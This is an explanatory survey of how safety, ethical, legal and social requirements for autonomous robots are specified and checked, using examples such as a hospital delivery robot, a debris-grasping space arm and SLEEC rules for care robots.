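# Safety, ethics and legal compliance as non-functional requirements for autonomous robots: how they are modelled and checked

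## What are non-functional requirements, and what does it mean to check them?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Engineers start by writing requirements, which state what the robot has to achieve and under what conditions. They traditionally divide these into functional requirements, which state what the system must do, and non-functional requirements, which set conditions on how it does it, such as how quickly or safely it must act and which laws it must follow. For a robot that carries meals around a hospital, "deliver the meal to the patient who ordered it" is a functional requirement, and "do not bump into anyone on the way" is a non-functional one.

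Functional and non-functional requirements often appear together. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on testing robots, uses a restaurant robot as its running example. Its "navigation" requirements are that the robot find its own way between kitchen and tables, not crash into people, and never exceed 0.8 metres per second. A robot could reach every table and still knock over customers. A human waiter would take conditions like these for granted, but for a robot, someone has to write them down and then check whether it meets them.

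### The qualities on the official list

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 lists the qualities a software or computing product may need. The 2023 edition has nine: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility (formerly portability) and safety. Functional suitability concerns the functions themselves, so not all nine are non-functional. ISO/IEC (2023) added safety in this edition, with five parts, which *ISO 25010*, an online guide to the standard, defines. A safe product keeps its operation within safe limits when it meets a hazard, recognises courses of events that could endanger people or property, puts itself into a safe state when something fails, warns of unacceptable risks in time for a reaction, and stays safe when engineers connect it to other components. For example,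 a delivery robot that stops by itself when its laser scanner fails satisfies the "fail safe" part.

The nine do not include privacy, ethics or obedience to the law, though confidentiality comes under security. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report that grew out of a research workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous systems need more. They add privacy, robustness (carrying on, perhaps at a lower level of service, after a fault or a bad input), trustworthiness, sustainability, ethics (together with responsibility and accountability), social and cultural norms, and transparency. Law has no entry of its own and appears only within others, such as ethics, which covers "regulations". The entries also overlap, since the report defines trustworthiness partly by fairness and the prevention of harm, which most people would count as ethics. The list is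 useful as a reminder of what to ask about, but an engineer could not check a robot against it as it stands.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the model to AI systems. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, the standard adds six finer-grained qualities, including transparency, robustness and the user's ability to control the system. It also changes the definition of functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances." ISO has a second edition in draft.

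### Goals with no clear-cut test

ISO/IEC wants engineers to specify and measure qualities "whenever possible", which implies that it isn't always possible. Since the 1990s, requirements engineers have used the word "softgoal" for a goal with no clear-cut test for whether a system has met it. "Be considerate towards patients" is a softgoal. Nobody can prove that a robot meets it, but people can collect evidence for and against. If there is plenty for and little against, they treat the goal as "satisficed", the economist Herbert Simon's word for good enough. The method also records how design choices affect different softgoals. For example, driving slowly past beds is more considerate but makes it harder to serve food hot. Recording these effects lets a team discuss trade-offs before it has any numbers. The drawback is that sensible people can disagree about the same evidence, and no program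 can settle the disagreement.

*Extending Behavior Trees for Robotic Missions with Quality Requirements* (Ghzouli, Wohlrab and Horkoff, 2025) applies the idea to robots in two stages. It starts from a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a robot's mission into tasks and single actions. Early in the design, an engineer tags a branch with a quality that it should satisfice, such as "performance" or "security". Later, the engineer attaches a requirement that the robot can meet or fail outright. For a laboratory robot that moves test tubes, "performance" becomes a limit of 30 seconds for reaching the charging station, and "confidentiality" becomes a rule that the robot must process the information on tube labels on board. The confidentiality example is more instructive because it turns a vague concern about patients' data into a definite rule about where the data may go, without needing a number.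 Six practitioners and researchers have tried the notation so far, so its usefulness on real projects is still uncertain.

### The dispute over the label

If confidentiality can become a rule about what the robot does with data, it is unclear what makes it non-functional. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, reviewed thirteen sources, from textbooks to engineering standards, and found no agreed definition. Some authors count legal and cultural constraints as non-functional, while others leave constraints out. Two of the standards do not define the term.

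He shows that whether a requirement counts as non-functional can depend on how it is worded. The requirement that a system "shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional under every definition he collected. It remains non-functional if an engineer rewrites it as a limit on the probability that an intruder gets in. But if the engineer rewrites it so that the database opens only to users with an authorised name and password, it becomes functional, although its purpose is still security.

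Glinz then connects a requirement's wording to how it can be checked. Engineers can review, test or formally verify a requirement that describes operations, and measure one that gives a quantity. They can't directly verify a purely qualitative requirement, so they rely on the judgement of the people concerned, build prototypes, or break the goal down into something more concrete. To resolve the confusion, Glinz proposes classifying a requirement by why it was written, so that the password rule remains a security requirement in any wording. He would keep "non-functional" for attributes, meaning performance and particular qualities such as reliability, and for constraints, which include legal and cultural ones. He had earlier proposed dropping the term, but found that working engineers needed it.

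Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined how many requirements that engineers call non-functional describe behaviour. They took 346 requirements labelled non-functional, or with the name of a quality, from 11 industrial specifications at five companies. After discarding some and splitting compound ones, they had 530. Of these, 74.7% described what the system does, and 25.3% described how it must be built or represented, such as which operating system it must run on. Among the behavioural requirements, 69.9% were plain logical statements, such as a demand that critical components restart after a failure, and another 13.6% added a time limit. Fewer than one in twenty involved probability. The researchers judged that about half of the 530 could be checked with an ordinary system test.

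These figures have large caveats. The specifications covered fields such as railways, finance and travel, and none was for an autonomous robot. In a pilot study, independent raters agreed so poorly that the researchers rebuilt their scheme and then classified the requirements as a pair. They also excluded about 16% of the original requirements, either because these concerned the development process or because they were too vague or incomplete to understand. "Treat patients with dignity" might well have been excluded for the second reason. Of the 530 requirements, 68 only referred to a standard. The researchers could not consult those standards, so they counted such requirements as not describing behaviour. "Comply with data protection law" has the same form, and nobody can tell what behaviour it requires without reading the law.

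*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, still divides requirements into functional and non-functional, and Chur and colleagues remark that the second term often covers functional requirements that nobody has specified fully. For robots, how a requirement can be checked depends on its wording, whatever label people give it to show why they care about it. A safety, legal or ethical requirement restated as behaviour can go through the same tests and tools as "deliver the meal". SLEEC rules, a notation for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, exist to make that restatement possible. The restatement may miss part of the original requirement, since a robot can obey every rule that a committee has derived from "dignity" and still treat a patient badly.

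### Verification, validation and testing

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the distinction. In verification, engineers ask "Am I building the product right?", and in validation they ask "Am I building the right product?" Suppose a hospital limits its robot to 0.8 metres per second. Engineers who establish that it never goes faster have verified the limit. But if that speed frightens patients on crutches in a narrow corridor, the limit is wrong, and more speed measurements won't reveal the problem. Both activities need a written specification. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that every technique for showing that an autonomous system deserves trust depends on one.

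Testing is the familiar way to verify a robot. A tester sets up a starting situation, gives the robot an input and compares what happens with what should happen. There are usually infinitely many possible situations, so the tester has to choose which ones to test. Tests on a physical robot are slow and, early in development, can endanger the people running them, which makes simulation attractive. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field trial. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude from their survey of the field, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, that tests and simulation are not enough on their own to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

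Formal methods add a mathematical way to check requirements. The engineer builds a formal model, a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. The engineer then writes the requirement as a property, a logical statement that is either true or false of the model. Most requirements on robots concern when things happen, so properties are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (written G), "eventually" (F) and "at the next step" (X) to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". Few people write temporal logic fluently. The FRET tool lets users write requirements in a restricted form of English, which it translates into temporal logic.

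Model checking then compares the two automatically. A program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach and looks for a run that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample, a sequence of events that an engineer can read and replay. If it finds none, the property holds for every run of the model, however long.

### A delivery robot as a small example

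Imagine the hospital robot reduced to two facts: it is moving or stopped, and a person is near or not. That gives four states. At each step the robot reads its sensor. If the sensor shows a person near, the robot is stopped at the next step, and otherwise it is moving. People come and go as they like, so the model allows both possibilities at every step. The requirement is "always, if a person is near and the robot is moving, it is stopped at the next step", or in symbols:

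G((near ∧ moving) → X ¬moving)

The property needs checking in only one of the four states, where a person is near and the robot is moving. This state has two possible next states. In one the person is still near, and in the other the person has left. The robot is stopped in both, so the property holds.

Now suppose that a designer, to save power, has the robot read the sensor only at every second step and carry on as before in between. The model needs one more fact, whether this is a reading step, and so has eight states. Starting from a stopped robot in an empty corridor, a model checker finds this run:

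| Step | Person near? | Sensor | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | read, shows clear | stopped |
| 1 | yes | not read | moving |
| 2 | yes | read, shows person | moving |

A person is near the robot at step 1, but the robot is still moving at step 2, so the property is false and the table is the counterexample. The robot stops at step 3, one step late. If a step lasts half a second and the robot drives at 0.8 metres per second, it travels 40 centimetres too far.

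The design also fails the relaxed requirement "stopped within two steps". If the person steps in front of the robot at step 1 and out again before step 2, the sensor shows a clear corridor at step 2 and the robot never stops. The design does satisfy a weaker property: if a person is near the moving robot and still near one step later, the robot is stopped one step after that. Whether a hospital should accept this weaker property is a question of validation, which model checking cannot settle.

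Tests might have missed the fault. A scripted test with fixed timing could miss it every time if the tester always steps out at the moment of a reading. Stepping out at random moments exposes the fault about half the time, so ten independent tries would all miss it about once in a thousand.

The proof for the original design covers only a model in which the sensor never errs and the robot stops instantly. Sensors that sometimes miss a person need a probabilistic model. A robot that never moves also satisfies the property, so the engineer needs a functional property as well, such as "eventually, the meal arrives". That property is false in this model, because a person might stand in front of the robot forever. The usual solution is what Farrell and colleagues describe as the assumption/guarantee style, in which the engineer assumes that people eventually move aside and proves that the meal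 then arrives. Someone still has to judge whether people on the ward do eventually move aside.

### Theorem proving and agent programs

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so thirty of them produce over a billion. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so their possible values cannot all be listed. Theorem proving does not require such a list. An engineer, with the help of a program, derives the property logically from the model's equations, and the result can cover every speed and distance. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues includes such proofs for the navigation of a ground vehicle and the control of surgical robots. These proofs require expert labour, and a failed attempt does not usually produce a counterexample.

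Another way to reduce the work is to check only the robot's decisions. In an agent program, the engineer writes the decision-making as beliefs ("a person is near"), goals ("the meal is at bed 12") and plans ("if a person is near, stop"). A checker can inspect these directly and work through the choices the robot would make under every combination of beliefs. Researchers have applied one such tool, AJPF, to pilotless aircraft. Luckcuck recommends explicit agent programs for high-level decisions because they are far easier for people to inspect than a trained neural network. However, engineers have to write all the rules by hand, and a trained network is often better for tasks such as recognising objects.

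The checker verifies only that the robot chooses correctly given what it believes. In the power-saving design, the robot at step 1 still believes that the corridor is clear, so its decision to keep moving follows its plans even though a person is in front of it.

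## How is a safety requirement turned into something that can be proved?

An engineer starts from a hazard, a way someone could get hurt, such as a moving arm hitting a worker. The engineer then finds something a sensor can measure, such as the distance between the arm and the worker, and works out the value at which the danger begins. The engineer writes that threshold into a property and checks it with a model checker, a proof, or a program that monitors the robot. The check shows whether the robot satisfies the property, but usually not whether the threshold is wrong.

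### How far a factory robot must keep from a person

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually known by its number, ISO/TS 15066, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its four ways of working is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the nearest person and the robot slows or stops if that person comes too close. "Too close" means closer than the protective separation distance, Sp. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula:

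Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can travel before the robot is at rest, which takes the robot's reaction time Tr plus its stopping time Ts. If engineers have no measurement of the person's speed, they can assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, so that Sh = 1.6 × (Tr + Ts).
- Sr is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far it travels while braking.
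- C is the intrusion distance, how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 metres. Let C be 0.20 metres, Zd 0.05 and Zr 0.01. Then

Sp = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.15 metres.

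More than half of this distance comes from the person's own walking. If the arm moves at half the speed with equally strong brakes, the distance falls to about 0.75 metres, so people can come nearer.

To prove the formula, suppose the robot begins to react when the gap has shrunk to Sp. By the time it stops, the person has covered at most Sh and the robot at most Sr + Ss. At least C + Zd + Zr remains, 26 centimetres in the example, to allow for an outstretched arm and sensor errors. The property to check is therefore "always, if the distance falls to Sp, the robot starts braking within 0.1 seconds and is at rest 0.3 seconds after that". A similar argument gives the safe following distance between cars.

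The proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop. The robot would move another 0.25 metres in that time, so the two could collide before the arm stops. For gaps under half a metre, engineers assume 2.0 metres per second, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025).

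The reaction time also needs careful measurement, since each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres in the example. Bricher and Müller measured it for an experimental system that finds people in camera images with neural networks. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb, and they timed how long the robot then took to slow down. They repeated this for 300 seconds with each network and used the longest delay. The worst cases came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The hospital robot that reads its sensor only at every second step has the same weakness. Bricher and Müller do not present their system as a real safety system, which they say would need further margins for hardware faults.

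Long safety distances slow factories down, so there is pressure to shorten them. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary sensors can't tell a worker from a driverless cart, so a robot stops for both. They propose a smaller distance for machines and use thermal cameras to tell the two apart, detecting people up to 4 metres away. However, this adds a condition to the property, "if the object is a person", and the robot's safety then depends on classifying the object correctly. Clothing, helmets and masks hide some of the body heat that the cameras rely on.

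In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for installing industrial robots. The new edition includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and gives the separation distance its own annex (ISO, 2025). The annex is normative, so an installer who relies on a separation distance must follow it to claim conformity. The edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be collaborative. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the same arm a different distance when its sensor is slower. The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover the hospital's meal robot.

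### Monitoring the distance in a simulated factory

In the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams write software to control a robot that collects parts and assembles them into kits in a simulated warehouse. The 2020 scoring covered choosing the right parts, placing them accurately and working fast, but not keeping a distance from the simulated workers. The organisers could report a collision only afterwards, and a team whose robot hit a worker could still get the top score.

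Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, added a runtime monitor, a program that watches a running robot and reports when it breaks a property. They built it with ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which a robot's software components exchange messages. The monitor reads those messages, so the researchers did not need the teams' code. No existing message carried the speeds or the distance, so they wrote a component that published all three 100 times a second. They then required each of these snapshots to satisfy

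distance ≥ (person's speed × 2.5) + (robot's speed × 1.0) + 0 + 2.6

where the times are in seconds and the last two terms in metres. The 2.5 seconds combine 1.0 for sensing and 1.5 for stopping. When a sample controller drove the robot towards a worker, the monitor logged an error before the collision.

That is a useful result for a proof of concept, but the property can be violated when the robot has done nothing wrong. The required distance is 7.6 metres when a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and 2.6 metres when both are standing still. Someone who walks up to a parked robot and waits 2 metres away therefore violates the property. The calculation also sets the robot's braking distance to zero, which seems optimistic for a machine with a stopping time of 1.5 seconds, although the generous 2.6 metres probably makes up for it. A competition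 that took points off for every violation would do better with a property about what the robot does when someone comes near, since a robot can't control where people walk.

### An arm that grasps space debris

Many requirements are harder to trace to a formula. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes work on a spacecraft arm that grips a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. The software was almost complete when the team set out to verify it, so they had to derive many of the requirements from the existing system.

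They first described the system in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a notation for a system's hardware and software parts and the data that passes between them. In their model, the camera sends an image to a component that cleans it up, a second component chooses the best place to grip, and a controller moves the arm and gripper. The original code cleaned the image and chose the grip in one block. The team split that block in two so that each part could have its own requirements and a monitor could read the data passing between them.

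Next the team wrote two requirements for the whole system: a functional one, that the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and a safety one, that it must not collide with the target. From these they derived 18 more detailed requirements, and they wrote all 20 in FRET's restricted English. A FRET requirement must name a component and a response, and can add a condition and a timing. The collision requirement became "SV shall always satisfy !collide(SV, TGT)", where SV is the spacecraft, TGT is the target and the exclamation mark means "not". No sensor measures "collide", so the team broke the requirement down further. Only the gripper may touch the target, and it may do so only at the chosen point and with a force of 180 newtons.

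The translation did not always preserve the meaning. One English requirement is that the software shall generate several candidate grasps, but the FRET version only requires the number of candidates to be at least zero, which is true even if the software finds none. Another detailed requirement is that the spacecraft's position shall not equal the target's. If a position is a single point, two large objects can overlap and still satisfy this requirement. FRET accepts both requirements because nothing is wrong with their grammar or logic, so someone has to read the formal version and check what it would allow.

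The team checked the two software components with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and Dafny tries to prove that the second condition always follows from the first. For code that repeats, the programmer usually also has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For the cleaning component, the team proved that if the camera's image contains any points, the cleaned image does too, and never more than the original. While proving this, they found a case in which every point is too far away and the filter removes them all. They added a branch to the Dafny version that returns the original image in this case, so the property holds, but the next component receives an image full of background. For the component that picks the grasp, they proved that it returns one of the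 grasps it has calculated, and raises a flag if there are none.

Dafny proved everything automatically, but it checked the team's hand translation of the algorithm rather than the Python code that the spacecraft runs. The team wrote simplified versions of library functions that Dafny lacks, and Dafny calculates with exact real numbers, whereas Python rounds. An error in the translation or a bug in a Python library could therefore go undetected.

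Properties of the arm and gripper needed a different approach, so the team built ROSMonitoring monitors for eight of the requirements. A monitor often can't reach a final verdict while the robot is still running, because a property such as "the image has never been empty" may be true so far and become false a second later. The monitors therefore distinguish "true so far" and "false so far" from verdicts that no later event can change. In these experiments they read log files after each run, so they could not have given warnings during it.

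The team then introduced a fault by reducing the grip force to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. Two monitors reported violations, one for the grip force and one for the pulling distance. In the log, the weak grip appears immediately before the loss of the target, so even a live monitor might have given very little warning.

The monitors were more informative when nobody had planned a fault. In simulation the arm met the requirements for pulling distance and grip force. On the laboratory testbed, which uses real arms and a real gripper, it broke both:

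| Requirement | In simulation | On the testbed | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | met | the arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with 180 newtons | met | 180 newtons is the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

Luckcuck calls this kind of difference between a model and the world the "reality gap". The team changed the requirements rather than the robot. Relaxing a threshold because the robot fails it should worry people, since a team could make any robot pass that way. This change has some justification, because the researchers chose the new force range by experiment, and the weak grip that let the target slip was well below it. But all their experiments used one kind of target, which stayed still until the arm touched it. Real debris may tumble, and the team acknowledges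 that a deployed system would need a way to tell whether the target is motionless.

The paper is also inconsistent about the unit of the pulling distance. Its list of requirements gives the distance in metres, but its discussion gives the same figures in centimetres. The FRET version has no unit, so a checker would accept either reading.

### Checking a home assistant's rules

Care-O-bot is a robot assistant that researchers tried out at the University of Hertfordshire, in a house fitted with sensors that report what the occupants are doing. According to the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, the robot follows groups of high-level rules that determine when it moves, speaks or changes its lights. A rule might be "if the doorbell rings, go to the living room and tell the person".

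Researchers at Liverpool and elsewhere verified those decisions by model checking. In *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, Cucco, Fisher and colleagues describe how they modelled the robot and the house in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, and translated the result into the input language of a model checker. Model checking suits a set of rules because rules that look sensible alone can still interfere with one another. For instance, the doorbell rule might call the robot away just as it should be reminding someone to take medicine. A model checker tries that case along with all the others, so a tester doesn't have to think of it. Users of Care-O-bot could also add their own behaviours, and the researchers provided support for verifying these, which matters because a new rule can interfere with existing ones.

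### What each kind of check guarantees

Engineering a safe robot usually takes more than one of these methods, because they suit different requirements. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015) describes a robot that hands objects to a person. The researchers took five requirements from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and from what they wanted the robot to do. Four concern sequences of events, such as releasing the object only if the person's gaze, grip and hand position are right, and could be checked both on a model and with monitors. The fifth is that the robot shall not close its gripper when the person is too close. The researchers judged that only a monitor was suitable for this one, because it depends on continuously changing positions.

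Model checking covers every run, but only of the model. If the model of Care-O-bot's house leaves out a second resident, the result does not apply to a house with two. A proof about code covers every input that meets the stated conditions, including values no tester would try, but it applies only to that code. Tests and monitors examine the real machine, including its gripper and its delays. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes monitors as giving precise information about the runs they observe, but with limited coverage. Dafny could not have revealed that the gripper has trouble reaching 180 newtons, because nobody had written that fact about the motor into the program.

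If a program and its proofs are written in the same language, the code that was proved can run without being translated. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) does this for a factory robot safety monitor, using Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The monitor compares distance, speed and force with stored thresholds and classes the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then chooses whether the robot should continue, slow down, or make a protective or emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor lets the robot continue unhindered only if it has classed the situation as safe, and that it always chooses the mildest action its policy permits.

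These theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, even an unsafe stopping distance of one millimetre. Rashid leaves whoever installs the monitor to establish that the thresholds are right. The monitor also checks each moment separately, so the proofs do not establish that the robot will stop before it reaches the person. An engineer still needs the separation formula and measurements of the robot's delays to establish that. Rashid ran the monitor on seven invented situations, with no physical robot or live sensors.

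*ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends ROSMonitoring beyond reporting to enforcement, in which the monitor can intervene when a robot is about to break a property. This enforcement applies to ROS "actions", which are longer tasks such as driving to a room. Enforcement makes the choice of threshold matter more, because a bad threshold then changes what the robot does.

### Why safety is the easiest to formalise

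Most of the safety requirements above can be expressed as distances, speeds, forces and times. Sensors can measure these, and physics relates them to harm, so an engineer can calculate how much room a robot needs to stop. People also tend to agree on what counts as a safety failure, such as a robot running into a worker, whereas two nurses might well disagree about whether a robot has been disrespectful to a patient. A legal requirement may depend on words such as "reasonable", which have no unit of measurement.

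The numbers still depend partly on judgement. The 1.6 metres per second is a convention about how fast people walk, and a factory where people often run would need a higher figure. ISO/TS 15066 also limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person when contact is allowed, and its introduction says these values "are expected to evolve in future editions".

Some harms to a worker are harder to express as physical quantities. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention that safety can include protecting people from the psychological harm of threatening movements. A robot arm could repeatedly frighten the person beside it without ever violating the separation distance.

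## How does an ethical or social principle become a precise rule?

Engineers have no formula for how much a robot may frighten people or compromise their privacy or dignity, so people have to agree on which situations matter and what the robot should do in each. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, developed a method for reaching such agreements and writing them down as SLEEC rules. They call it a proof of concept and apply it to a robot that helps someone get dressed at home.

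### From a principle to a rule

The method starts with a list of principles. Townsend and colleagues take the philosopher W. D. Ross's basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and add principles from law, professional codes, religion and local custom. They don't rank the principles in advance, because they think each one's importance depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, they choose privacy, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for the user's autonomy.

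A robot cannot detect autonomy directly, so the team looks for a proxy, something observable that can stand in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxies are the user's assent and instructions. For privacy, they are whether anyone can see the user undressed and how the robot handles personal data.

Roboticists then list what the robot can sense and do, and the group asks how each capability could support or harm each proxy. For example, voice recognition lets the robot hear whether the user assents. A camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one. A voice-only call to the support team brings help without showing an undressed user on video. A rule about distress is useless if the robot cannot detect distress, so the team has to drop the rule or add the capability.

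These links suggest preliminary rules. To respect autonomy, the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. Users, carers, ethicists, lawyers and others then look for principles that the rule might offend, and add exceptions:

1. If the user is undressed, open curtains would expose them. The robot therefore keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
2. A refusal might upset the user badly. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

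For each version of the rule, the group records which principles it helps and which it harms. The final rule is better for autonomy and psychological health and worse for privacy. The group then checks it again, because each exception can create a new problem.

The curtain rule can still be criticised. A competent adult might not mind an open curtain, and people can usually waive their privacy. A human carer would probably remind the user that they are undressed and then do as they ask, whereas this robot opens the curtain only if the user becomes highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the people taking part. They do not expect discussion to settle every disagreement, but they think an open process gives the result some legitimacy.

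### The SLEEC language

Rules in ordinary English can still be ambiguous. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language for SLEEC rules, developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Its running example is a drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse and sprays water on it until the fire brigade arrives.

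A specification begins by naming what the robot can do and sense:

- An event happens at a particular moment, such as CameraStart, when a human operator switches on the camera, or SoundAlarm.
- A measure is a value that the robot can read whenever a rule needs it. It can be true or false (personNearby), a number (temperature) or a point on a scale (windSpeed, which is light, moderate or strong).
- A constant is a fixed setting, such as ALARM_DEADLINE. The team can leave its value open until someone deploys the robot.

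The rules follow. A basic rule has the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, with or without a condition on measures, and "within" sets a deadline for the response. "Otherwise" gives a second response in case the robot misses the deadline:

`when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome`

Here the drone must warn a person nearby that it is filming. If it hasn't done so within two seconds, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken, it must fly home. A response can also be a prohibition, such as `not GoHome within 5 minutes`. Every prohibition needs a time limit, or it would last forever.

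"Unless" introduces a defeater, a condition on measures that cancels the response or replaces it with another. If several defeaters hold at once, the last one in the rule wins. The drone's Rule4 has two:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What Rule4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | sound the alarm |
| yes | no | fly home |
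| no | yes | nothing |
| yes | yes | nothing |

The drone flies home when a person is near because a loud alarm beside someone is antisocial. The temperature defeater uses great heat as a sign of fire, and a fire outweighs concerns about filming a bystander. If the rule's author swapped the two defeaters, the last row would change to "fly home", and the drone would leave the fire. But heat can have other causes, so on a 36-degree summer day Rule4 lets the drone film a bystander without a warning even if nothing is burning.

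A defeater cancels only the rule that contains it. Another sample rule for the drone requires the alarm whenever the camera starts with a person nearby, and that rule still applies at 40 degrees.

Timing can also cause surprises. The drone reads the measures once, when the trigger happens, so the required response stays the same if a person walks up a second later. Rule4 gives no deadline for the alarm, and in the semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues any amount of time may pass before it sounds. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) built a different checker for the language, described in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. It treats a missing deadline as zero, so the alarm must sound at once. A team that cares about the difference should state the deadline in the rule.

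### Three rules for a care robot

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues apply the method to ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency. They give three sample rules.

R1 is `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`. The reminder benefits the user, who might forget to eat. The defeater protects the user's autonomy, since the robot should not interrupt someone who is busy.

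R2 is `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. Calinescu and colleagues do not assign it a principle individually, but avoiding harm is the obvious one. The rule has no defeater, so the user cannot stop the call.

R3, the rule for falls, begins `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. Its defeater is `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. The defeater is based on the principle of autonomy, with assent as the proxy, so a person who has slipped and feels fine can refuse an ambulance.

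R3 fits poorly with the way people give assent. In the language, the robot can read a measure immediately, but asking someone and waiting for the answer takes time. People also change their minds. Suppose a user falls, tells the robot not to call anyone, and a minute later asks for help. The robot has already read the measure, so R3 still forbids the call for another three minutes.

### Writing the rules in other logics

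Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that ordinary classical logic is enough for rules of this kind. They begin with the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" implies that she attends if she is not in Rome, but not that she stays away if she is, because she might join remotely. "A unless B" therefore means only "if not B, then A", and the rule has to state separately what happens if B is true.

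Let a mean that the user asks for open curtains, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o mean that the robot must open the curtains, n that it must not, and s that it must explain why. The curtain rule becomes three statements, all of which must hold:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Standard software can then work out the robot's obligations from what it senses. Troquard and colleagues demonstrate this in Prolog, a logic programming language. They also prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A robot with a few dozen rules is unlikely to have this problem.

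The translation does not always agree with the SLEEC language. Troquard and colleagues treat each "unless" as an exception to the exception before it, so a later one counts only if the earlier ones hold. This makes no difference to the curtain rule, but it changes one row of the table for Rule4, so that the drone must sound the alarm when nobody is near and the temperature is above 35 degrees. This arguably fits the purpose of Rule4 better, since there is no privacy concern for the fire to outweigh when nobody is near. Troquard and colleagues mention the alternative grouping, which matches the SLEEC language, in a footnote. Two teams could start from the same English sentence and build drones that behave differently.

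Classical logic also treats o and n as unrelated symbols. If one rule requires open curtains (o) and another forbids them (n), both symbols are true, and the software reports no contradiction unless an engineer adds a statement that o and n cannot both be true.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express such a principle as a precise rule. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move and permitted if it is true after at least one. As long as the robot has some permitted move, "open" and "do not open" cannot both be obligatory, since no move can satisfy both.

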